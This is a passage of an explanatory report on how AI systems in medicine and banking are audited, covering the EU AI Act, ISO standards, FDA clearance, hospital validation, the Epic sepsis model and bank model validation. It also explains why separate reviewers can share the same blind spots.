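# Independent auditing of AI in medicine, finance and infrastructure, and why reviewers can miss the same faults

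## What is an independent audit of an AI system, and who carries it out?

An audit of an AI system is a structured examination of the system, or of the organisation running it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. People usually call an audit independent when the auditor neither built the system nor stands to gain from a good result. Hospitals, banks and operators of railways or power grids rely on such audits because they buy a lot of software that they cannot easily inspect, such as programs that flag suspicious X-rays, score loan applicants or predict when a transformer will fail.

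Independent auditing of AI borrows from financial auditing. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, made the comparison early on. It says that when the United States got its generally accepted accounting principles in 1973, the securities regulator made listed companies adopt them in under eighteen months, and that investors have mostly trusted audited accounts since, with Enron as the exception. The paper proposes similar pass-or-fail rules for safety-critical AI, plus a recorder like an aircraft's black box. AI auditing is somewhat less developed than the comparison suggests, because accountants work from settled rules, whereas European lawmakers postponed their own AI requirements in 2026 partly because the technical standards were not ready.

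People often use several related terms as if they meant "audit". Assurance is the whole body of evidence and argument that gives others justified confidence in a system, and an audit report is one part of it. Validation means testing whether a model works for its intended use, preferably with people who didn't build it and data that wasn't used to build it. Certification is an outside body's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a given set of requirements. Conformity assessment is a legal term. In the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, it means demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, which the maker can often do alone.

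The Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, use "validation data" for data that help a developer tune a model during development, and "testing data" for data used in the independent evaluation at the end. A developer who reports good validation results may therefore mean results on data that were used to tune the model.

In this report, a reviewer is any person, organisation or AI model that checks a system or its outputs. Reviewers can be the system's maker (the Act's "provider"), the organisation that uses it (the "deployer", such as a hospital, rather than the patient), or a third party. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the British department for science and technology (DSIT), includes the same three groups. The maker knows most about the system, while the deployer knows most about the setting in which it is used. A third party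 has less reason to want the system to pass, but it depends on the maker and deployer for nearly all its information.

The term "third party" covers different kinds of auditor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and sorted auditors into public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, auditors selected by the audited company, and internal auditors. A government inspector and a consultancy paid by the company it audits are both third parties, and whether this difference affects their findings is an empirical question. The paper also divided an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different people may do each. In American nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies judge the evidence, but the plants' internal auditors help to collect it.

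### A hospital alert and its four reviewers

In an invented case, a company sells hospitals a model that monitors each patient's temperature, pulse and blood test results, and alerts a nurse when the patient seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer tests the model on old patient records. A regulator clears it for sale. The hospital's AI committee tries it on its own recent patients before switching it on. Later, an accreditor, which inspects the hospital every few years, reviews how the hospital manages its AI systems and finds nothing wrong.

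Every audit requires decisions about what to examine, which criteria to apply, what access the auditor needs, and who receives the result. The four reviewers here made different choices on nearly all of these.

| Reviewer | What it examines | Criteria | Access | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model | Its own target: alerts for at least 85% of sepsis cases | Code, training data, the model itself | Its managers; the regulator and buyers get a summary |
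| Regulator | The model and its intended purpose | Legal requirements for safety and performance | The developer's documents and test results | The developer; the public gets a short notice |
| Hospital committee | The model in use on the wards | The hospital's limits for missed cases and false alarms | Alerts and patient records, but not the model's insides | Hospital managers and ward staff |
| Accreditor | The organisation | The accreditor's own standards | Policies, minutes, interviews | The hospital; the public learns only whether it passed |

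A pass for the model is little evidence about the hospital using it, and the reverse is also true. A well-run hospital can buy a bad model, and a good model can do badly on a ward where nobody answers the alerts. Auditors call a review "black-box" when they can only feed in cases and look at the answers, and "white-box" when they can inspect the model's internal workings. More access does not guarantee better evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that an auditor may see everything and still be reading logs that the audited company could have rewritten.

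All four reviewers passed the alert model. All four also relied, directly or at one remove, on the same diagnostic labels.

Scoring a sepsis alert requires a reference standard, which is the record of who had sepsis that the scorers treat as correct. Here it was the diagnosis code that doctors enter when a patient leaves hospital. Suppose that out of every 100 patients with sepsis, 20 never had a fever, and doctors recorded those 20 as having pneumonia or kidney failure. The developer trained the model on these codes, so it learned not to raise alerts for such patients. It raises an alert for 72 of the 80 patients with a sepsis code and for none of the other 20. The developer therefore reports that the model detects 90% of sepsis cases, when it actually detects 72%.

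The regulator read the 90% figure in the developer's file. The hospital committee tested the model on new patients, but it checked the results against discharge codes that its own doctors had entered out of the same habit, and it also got about 90%. The accreditor confirmed that the committee had run a test and that the model had met the hospital's limits.

Three terms follow from the case:

- A miss is a fault that was present and that a reviewer did not report. The fault here is the model's silence on feverless sepsis, and there were four misses. (The word refers to the reviewers. The patients for whom no alert sounded are the fault itself.)
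- A shared blind spot is a kind of fault that several reviewers miss together more often than chance would produce. One joint miss could be bad luck. In this case the cause is plain, and a fifth reviewer scoring by the same codes would very likely have passed the model too, while one doctor rereading the full notes of some "pneumonia" patients might have caught the fault in an afternoon.
- Distribution shift is a change in the cases a system meets, so that they no longer resemble those it was built and tested on. Say the hospital opens a transplant ward, where patients take drugs that can suppress fever, and now 50 of every 100 sepsis patients have none. The model raises an alert for 45 of the 50 who do, and for nobody else.

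Nobody has changed the model, but it now catches 45% of sepsis cases, down from 72%. If doctors keep coding as before, the hospital's monitoring will still show 90% (45 out of 50).

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act contains the broadest legal rules on such reviews. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and a conformity assessment checks whether a system meets them. As of December 2026, the requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late standards and late national arrangements for assessing conformity.

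According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules in the amended Act apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services among those fields. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety law (Annex I), the rules apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

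Who does the assessing depends on the kind of system. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, together with the 2026 changes:

- For biometric systems, the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, or the common specifications that can stand in for them. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated.
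- For every other stand-alone system on the list, including credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure, the provider assesses itself and no notified body takes part.
- For AI in medical devices and many other products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. The 2026 text adds that a manufacturer need not choose third-party assessment merely because the product has a high-risk AI system as a safety component.
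- For aircraft and, since the 2026 changes, machinery, the sector's own law governs nearly everything.

Under the self-assessment procedure in *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and post-sale monitoring match that documentation. The maker of a credit-scoring model can therefore complete the Act's conformity assessment without anyone outside the company seeing the model, though other laws may well bring in other reviewers, as banking supervision does. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess these systems, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and how many notified bodies have the capacity to assess them.

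When a notified body is involved, it formally has wide access. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives it the technical documentation and, where relevant to its task, full access to the training, validation and testing data. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have failed. The provider chooses the notified body and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another, so only one notified body gives an opinion. The notified body sends its decision to the provider.

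A substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment. The transplant ward would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the definition covers changes to the system or its intended purpose, and only the patients changed. The Act relies mainly on the provider's monitoring after sale to catch such problems, and for the alert, that monitoring would use the same discharge codes.

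### The ISO standards and the British roadmap

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI. It applies to organisations that provide, develop or use AI, so the alert's developer and the hospital could both seek a certificate. The audit examines the organisation. A certified developer should have an orderly process for choosing its reference standard, but the certificate does not show whether the discharge codes were right.

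Certifiers also need oversight. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. It sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify against ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. IEC (2025), ISO's partner in the work, classes this certification as a third-party activity, so an organisation cannot certify itself. Much of the new material concerns the skills of certifiers' staff, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, says specific competence criteria are needed because the market is new.

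Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's conformity assessment, and DSIT's roadmap is a plan for building an auditing profession. DSIT counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and noted that third-party firms were a relatively small part of it. Limited access to information is one obstacle for auditors. *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes companies that withhold data over confidentiality or security, or because they do not know what an auditor needs. DSIT's roadmap promised a consortium to professionalise the market, a skills framework, a map of the information auditors should get, and an innovation fund. A year later, the consortium existed and was still working on the skills framework, the map and a voluntary code of ethics, according to *One year on*, a progress note from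 the technology trade association techUK.

### What these rules mean by "independent"

The Act defines independence most exactly, but only for notified bodies. Under the European Commission's *Article 31*, a notified body must be independent of the provider, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The body, its top management and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that would compromise their judgement. Self-assessment carries no such condition because providers assess their own systems. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to be impartial. The British roadmap includes independence among its themes but imposes no requirements yet. Ghanem and Al-Bander found that the British government's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI calls for testers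 "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they must be.

These definitions are useful, but they concern people and money. A notified body could meet every requirement of Article 31 and still score the hospital alert against discharge codes. The article also calls for notified bodies to take part in European standards work or keep up with it. That should make their verdicts more consistent, but any gap in a standard is then likely to affect all of their assessments.

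Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that independence should be graded on three separate counts: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the audited system share technical components such as the underlying AI model, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. They read Article 43 and ISO/IEC 42006 as covering only the first, which seems right. Their scheme improves on a yes-or-no label, but it is still a proposal, and its numbers come from a model with assumed values. It would not have flagged the hospital case either, because their list of shared components includes AI models, fine-tuning data, software tools, filters and hosting, but not the labels reviewers use to score a system. A human committee rechecking the alert would therefore count as sharing nothing with it.

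## How is AI in medicine audited?

A diagnostic AI device has much the same reviewers as the hypothetical sepsis alert: its maker, a regulator or notified body, the hospital that buys it and perhaps an accreditor. In principle, someone also monitors how the device performs in daily use.

Suppose a company makes a program that reads chest X-rays in emergency departments and moves any with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. The company tests it in a common way, by gathering 300 old X-rays from four hospitals and asking three radiologists to look at each one. Their majority opinion is the reference standard. By that standard, 100 of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the program flags 90 of those.

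This reference standard can miss small collapsed lungs, because an X-ray taken while the patient lies flat often fails to show one that a CT scan would show. So the company has measured how often its program agrees with radiologists, which differs slightly from how often it finds collapsed lungs.

### Review before sale in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended use. Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) gives the example of a tool that transcribes clinical notes, which would probably escape FDA oversight until it started suggesting diagnoses. The X-ray program is clearly a device. Its maker has three possible routes to market, which DataGuidance lists by risk:

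- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The maker must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.
- A De Novo request is for devices of low to moderate risk that resemble nothing already on the market. The maker must show safety and effectiveness without leaning on an older product.
- A 510(k) notification is for devices that resemble an existing one, the "predicate". The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it, and usually needs no clinical trial.

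Nearly all makers take the third route, 510(k). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023, and 668 of them had come through 510(k). Only 323 of the public summaries gave a sample size for the maker's test, and the median was 300. Of the 305 summaries that described how the maker collected its data, 252 described purely retrospective collection, which uses only past cases. The demographic make-up of the people tested was described in 31 of the 691 summaries.

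A sample of 300 gives only a rough estimate of how well a program works for particular groups of patients. If the program detects 90 of 100 collapsed lungs, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 83% to 94%. If ten of those 100 collapsed lungs were in patients over 80 and the program detected nine, the interval for that group would be 60% to 98%.

The FDA's reviewers work from the maker's file and don't normally run the program on their own images. They can ask whether the test images were separate from the training images, whether the statistics are sound, and whether the results match the predicate's, but the data and the reference standard both come from the maker. Comparison with the predicate may not help much either. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that gaps in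 evidence can pass down a chain of predicates, because many of the older devices also lacked rigorous clinical testing.

AI makers often want to retrain a model after clearance, and a significant change would ordinarily need a new submission. Since 2022, American law has let them agree on changes with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the model, and assesses the risks and benefits. The X-ray company might propose to retrain every year on images from new brands of scanner, and to release each version only if it still detects at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed test set.

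The FDA reviews such a plan once, and the company then checks its own updates. That seems a reasonable trade-off for small changes, since a yearly submission for each would create too much paperwork. But the company will reuse the same test set for each update, so if the set leaves out a kind of patient, none of the checks will show how later versions perform on those patients.

### Review before sale in Europe

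The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and it is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The X-ray program would probably be class IIb. Makers of software in class I, the lowest, can generally declare conformity themselves.

The notified body audits the maker's quality management system and reviews its technical documentation, including a clinical evaluation in which the maker argues from data that the device does what it promises. Those data can come from the maker's own retrospective study or, under conditions, from published work on an equivalent device. For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body reads the files of a sample of devices, so it may certify a company with twenty similar programs after examining only a few of them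 closely. Certificates last up to five years. In between, the notified body returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, and at least once every five years without warning. (The EU AI Act's requirements become part of this assessment in August 2028.)

A European notified body therefore examines the manufacturer's organisation more closely than the FDA does before a 510(k) clearance, and re-examines it more regularly. But it is in much the same position as the FDA when judging whether the three radiologists were right. Notified bodies are often private companies, and the business of certifying AI has attracted investors. *Scarlet Raises $50M to Build AI-Native Medical Device Certification* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Scarlet, a certification body for AI devices, is expanding in Europe, the United States and Asia. Outsiders can learn less about European reviews than about American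 ones, because the European regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. This is one reason most counts of the evidence cover American clearances.

### Checks at the hospital

A careful hospital runs a new device silently before letting it affect patients' care. The X-ray program would score each incoming image without changing the radiologist's list, and the hospital would compare the scores with its own radiologists' reports. This local validation can reveal problems that the maker's data could not, such as poor performance on an unfamiliar scanner or in an older population.

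Auditing a program that detects collapsed lungs takes more X-rays than people tend to expect. If one emergency X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, a trial on 1,000 images will contain about ten cases, which is too few to tell a good program from a mediocre one. Getting 100 cases takes around 10,000 images. Even then, the reference standard is what radiologists saw on the X-ray, unless someone checks the records of patients who later had a CT scan.

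In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published the main US guidance for hospitals on using AI. It covers governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool, check that it suits their own patients, and keep monitoring it, more closely where it has more influence on care. The guidance is voluntary, and the value of a local validation depends on choices it leaves to each hospital, including how many cases to check, which reference standard to use, and what score is good enough.

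URAC, another accreditor, launched an accreditation for health care AI in 2025, with separate tracks for organisations that develop AI and those that use it. Gaikwad (2026), in *Under the Microscope*, writes from an accredited organisation's perspective and credits the programme with ensuring trustworthy governance of AI in health care decisions, though an organisation that has just passed has reason to praise the programme. Like the ISO certificates for management systems, this kind of accreditation mostly checks whether the hospital has a process and follows it.

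In daily use, the last check is usually the clinician. Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates problems with medical devices, doubts that this check is worth much unless hospitals measure how well it works. In his example of AI-assisted X-ray reading, reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), a hospital can require a doctor to look at each image, but it can't learn from a brief glance how often doctors catch serious errors. Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to override a tool or take it offline. Otherwise, a tool may keep running for days after a nurse notices a fault.

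### The medical algorithmic audit, step by step

Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, worked out a way to search for a device's errors before they hurt someone. They adapted a framework for internal audits at technology companies. For the X-ray program, the steps would go like this:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the device is for, what good it should do and who could come to harm. Here one harm is a patient with a collapsed lung who waits at the bottom of the list. Another is a radiologist who relaxes because the program raised no flag.
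2. **Mapping.** They trace the path from patient to scanner to program to radiologist to treatment, and ask what could go wrong at each point. They score each possible failure for its severity, its likely frequency and how hard it would be to notice, and multiply the scores. A missed collapsed lung might get 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, and a false alarm 2 × 8 × 2 = 32, so the auditors spend their time on the misses.
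3. **Collecting artefacts.** They gather the intended-use statement, descriptions of the training and test data, earlier studies, and the model or at least its outputs.
4. **Testing.** They read through the errors looking for patterns, compare results between groups of patients, and feed the program awkward inputs, such as rotated or badly exposed images.
5. **Reflection.** Developers and clinicians decide what to do about what they found. They might retrain the model, exclude some patients, add a manual check or abandon the device.
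6. **Follow-up.** The auditors write a summary, pass the errors on to the developer and other users, and set a date for the next audit.

The fourth step is the most important, as a study of collapsed lungs illustrates. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) examined a model trained on a public collection of chest X-rays. Many patients in the collection already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The model scored 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without, whose patients still needed treatment. The overall AUC of 0.87 did not reveal this gap, and the collection had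 no label for drains, so a radiologist had to add one.

In 2022, Oakden-Rayner and another team did an algorithmic audit of a model for detecting hip fractures. The model had outperformed radiologists in a reader study, with an AUC of 0.994 against 0.969. The audit revealed a higher error rate in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. It also showed that the original cut-off score no longer gave the same balance of misses and false alarms at a new hospital.

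Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share responsibility for these audits. Such a team would not be independent under Article 31 of the AI Act. It might still find more than a notified body would, because it looks at individual errors and can question the labels. But the method needs clinicians' time, access to the model's outputs and many cases, and small hospitals tend to lack all three.

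### How much evidence is there?

Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to count how many AI devices had undergone a proper clinical test. For every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025, they searched the FDA's summary pages for clinical trial registration numbers. They then looked up those trials and any linked publications, and separately searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for studies of patient outcomes.

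| Stage | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial has a patient-centred outcome here if the main thing it measured was something like death, stroke, readmission or quality of life. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for such outcomes. Industry sponsored 32 of them, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials.

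The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its own breakdown of their designs lists four as retrospective, so 30 is the safer number. The search was also biased towards finding few trials, because makers write the FDA summaries at the time of clearance and a trial that starts later will usually not appear in them. One such trial is MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported mammogram reading, which the paper cites in its introduction. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered studies and companies' private ones, and that they had no comparison group of devices without AI. The findings don't show that 1,354 devices have never had a test of any value, but the true numbers would have to be many times higher to be reassuring.

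Counts are higher when evidence is defined more loosely. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports an analysis of 903 devices in which 505 (56%) had a clinical performance study available at clearance. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 8.6% of devices had a reported formal clinical trial, 68.6% had a reported retrospective analysis, and the remaining 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and were cleared based on their similarity to a predicate device. So most devices have been tested on some real patient data, usually data that already existed, but very few have a trial showing that patients did better.

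Recalls suggest that some problems get through clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 devices in which 6% had been recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that 40% of recalled devices from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78% from established public companies and 97% from smaller public ones. These figures don't prove that missing validation leads to recalls, because many devices that were never recalled also lacked it. But the timing of the early recalls is about what one would expect if hospitals were discovering problems that a clinical test could have shown earlier.

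### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a hospital algorithm examined a sepsis prediction model from Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use. Epic offered the model, which the FDA had not cleared, as part of that software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

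The researchers chose their own reference standard. A patient had sepsis if the record met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it contained a sepsis diagnosis code backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. This gave 2,552 cases. At a cut-off within the range Epic recommends, its model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It also raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and about one in eight of those alerts was correct. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

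The model's value to doctors was lower still. Of the 2,552 patients, it flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not already treated with antibiotics in good time. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found a likely reason, also at Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture. The model seems to have largely picked up traces of the doctors' own suspicion, and this kind of overlap between clinicians and models makes a second reviewer close to useless.

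Both studies come from one academic hospital, and results elsewhere might have been better or worse. But their results differ from Epic's figures by too much to be chance. Part of the difference probably comes from the reference standard, because Epic had tied the onset of sepsis to when doctors intervened. Hundreds of hospitals had the data to discover this themselves.

Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. Some competing tools have gone through FDA review. Medical Device Network reports that the agency cleared eCART, an alert for patients who are getting worse, on data from nearly two million stays at 21 hospitals, a significant part of it collected prospectively. eCART predicts death or transfer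 to intensive care. These outcomes are useful to an auditor because recording a death doesn't depend on a diagnosis, although doctors still decide who goes to intensive care.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

A program that flags collapsed lungs gives one of two answers, but a generative model that drafts a whole radiology report can be wrong in many more ways and may word the same finding differently from one run to the next. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather ideas on how to review such devices. The paper states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

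Lenz (2026) explains the main proposals in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The FDA would rank each device by its autonomy and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of autonomy would be offering information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. A tool that explains a diagnosis in plain words would rank low on both measures, and one that orders drugs unsupervised would rank high.

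The FDA's review before sale would borrow from the way medicine examines and licenses doctors, an approach the agency calls "competency-based". The maker would first test the device on a benchmark, a reusable set of questions and cases, and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using, for example, real patient records, a silent trial in a hospital, actors playing patients, or a prospective study. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

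Lenz is fairly sceptical. Benchmarking and clinical confirmation seem to Lenz like new names for verification and validation, and the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary. The FDA has previously offered, in guidance on other devices, to accept later evidence in place of early evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so.

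The comparison with doctors has another weakness. Medical schools can give everyone the same exam because students' gaps in knowledge differ. If many devices run on the same language model, they may fail the same questions, and a reusable benchmark would then miss the same gaps in all of them. The FDA knows that makers often build on models they don't control, and the law firm Katten notes that the paper asks how its expectations should apply in that case. One idea is for the model's developer to give the FDA a master file of confidential information, which reviewers could consult for every device built on the model.

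*GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, counted more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice. Much of the argument is about who should be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to answer for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth group, also wants manufacturers to be responsible, along with change control plans and joint federal and state test schemes. The hospitals have a point, since developers have access to the model. But only hospitals have access to the patients, and Epic's model shows what can happen when hospitals leave the checking to the developer.

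Business groups worry more about the burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and exclude software that isn't legally a device. A year earlier, the FDA had asked how to monitor AI devices of all kinds after sale. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the manufacturers' association AdvaMed, which opposed "new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI" and preferred companies' existing quality systems. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* asks for manufacturers to have monitoring duties that rise with risk. It also points out that the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but none for a model that is slowly getting worse.

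The FDA is also funding research on using AI as the reviewer. It gave Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that would grade AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations, according to Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*. No panel of radiologists could read that many. The grades will be less reliable the more often the models miss the same findings.

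### Tracking devices after sale

Until now the FDA has had little systematic information on how AI devices perform once hospitals use them. It can order a manufacturer to collect data under section 522 of the device law, but it has said that its authority is limited and that it lacks the resources for much more surveillance (Paragon Health Institute, 2025). Voluntary reports include only the errors that somebody notices. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes an ECRI survey of 124 safety and compliance leaders, nearly a third of whom had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading.

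On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. The FDA had authorised more than 1,600 such devices by then. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of American hospitals, analyse 12 months of data on their use of the devices, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026).

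This would fill a gap because ECRI neither makes the devices nor buys them for patients, and data from many hospitals could reveal faults that appear at only a few sites or in too few patients for one hospital to notice. But results are some way off, since hospitals can join until March 2027, and the contract gives ECRI no power to take a device off the market. The hospitals that volunteer may be those that already monitor their AI well. To find collapsed lungs that both the X-ray program and the radiologists missed, ECRI would need CT scans as well as the radiologists' reports.

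## How are AI models in banks and markets audited?

Banks were checking statistical models long before most hospitals had any. In this work, called model risk management, a bank lists its models, tests each one before relying on it, has someone other than the builder criticise it, and monitors how it performs afterwards. In the United States, the practice took its modern shape in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, banks had gone into the 2008 crisis with models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and with too little independent challenge.

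On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Nearly everyone who reviews a model under SR 26-2 works for the bank or takes a fee from it. The developers test the model, a validator tests it again, and internal auditors check that the validator did the job. Government examiners are the main outsiders, and they mostly work from the bank's own files.

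### Which models get checked

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A program that estimates each loan applicant's chance of default is therefore a model, but a fixed rule to refuse anyone who went bankrupt in the past year is not, even if the rule turns away more people.

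The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". Adding it should save banks from validating trivial spreadsheets, but an error in a simple rule can cost a bank as much as an error in a model. The OCC (2026) made much the same point in a later framework for its examiners, saying that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

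How much checking a model gets depends on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) and purpose (a model used to meet regulatory requirements, for example, counts as more serious). If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may do little more than list and monitor it. The bank makes this judgement itself, so if it underrates a model, it will probably check it too little.

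### Validating a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank with $4 billion of personal loans builds a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fall 90 days behind on payments within a year. The bank trains it on 200,000 past loans and will refuse anyone whose estimated chance is above 8%. The model is material, so it gets a full validation, normally before its first use. The bank can start using the model earlier if it restricts what staff do with it or watches it more closely. SR 26-2 divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

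To assess conceptual soundness, the validator examines the model's design, including why the developers chose these data and inputs, and how good their own tests were. The validator may also build a simpler model for comparison. At this stage, the validator might notice that all 200,000 loans date from years of low unemployment.

An input can also be a bad choice even if it predicts well. *Response to Consultation*, by the American advocacy group Better Markets, describes a student-loan lender that settled with the Massachusetts attorney general for $2.5 million in July 2025. The lender's model had used the default rates of applicants' colleges, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges even when their own credit was strong. The model could easily have passed a test that measured only predictive accuracy.

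Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. The bank would expect 100 defaults, but 140 occurred. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10. The result would then be about four standard deviations above the expected number, and the model would almost certainly be wrong.

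But borrowers lose their jobs in the same recessions. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is only 0.001, the variance is about 6 times larger than if defaults were independent (1 + 4,999 × 0.001). The standard deviation rises to about 24, and 140 defaults could just reflect a bad year. The validator can't tell from one year of data whether the model or the economy was at fault.

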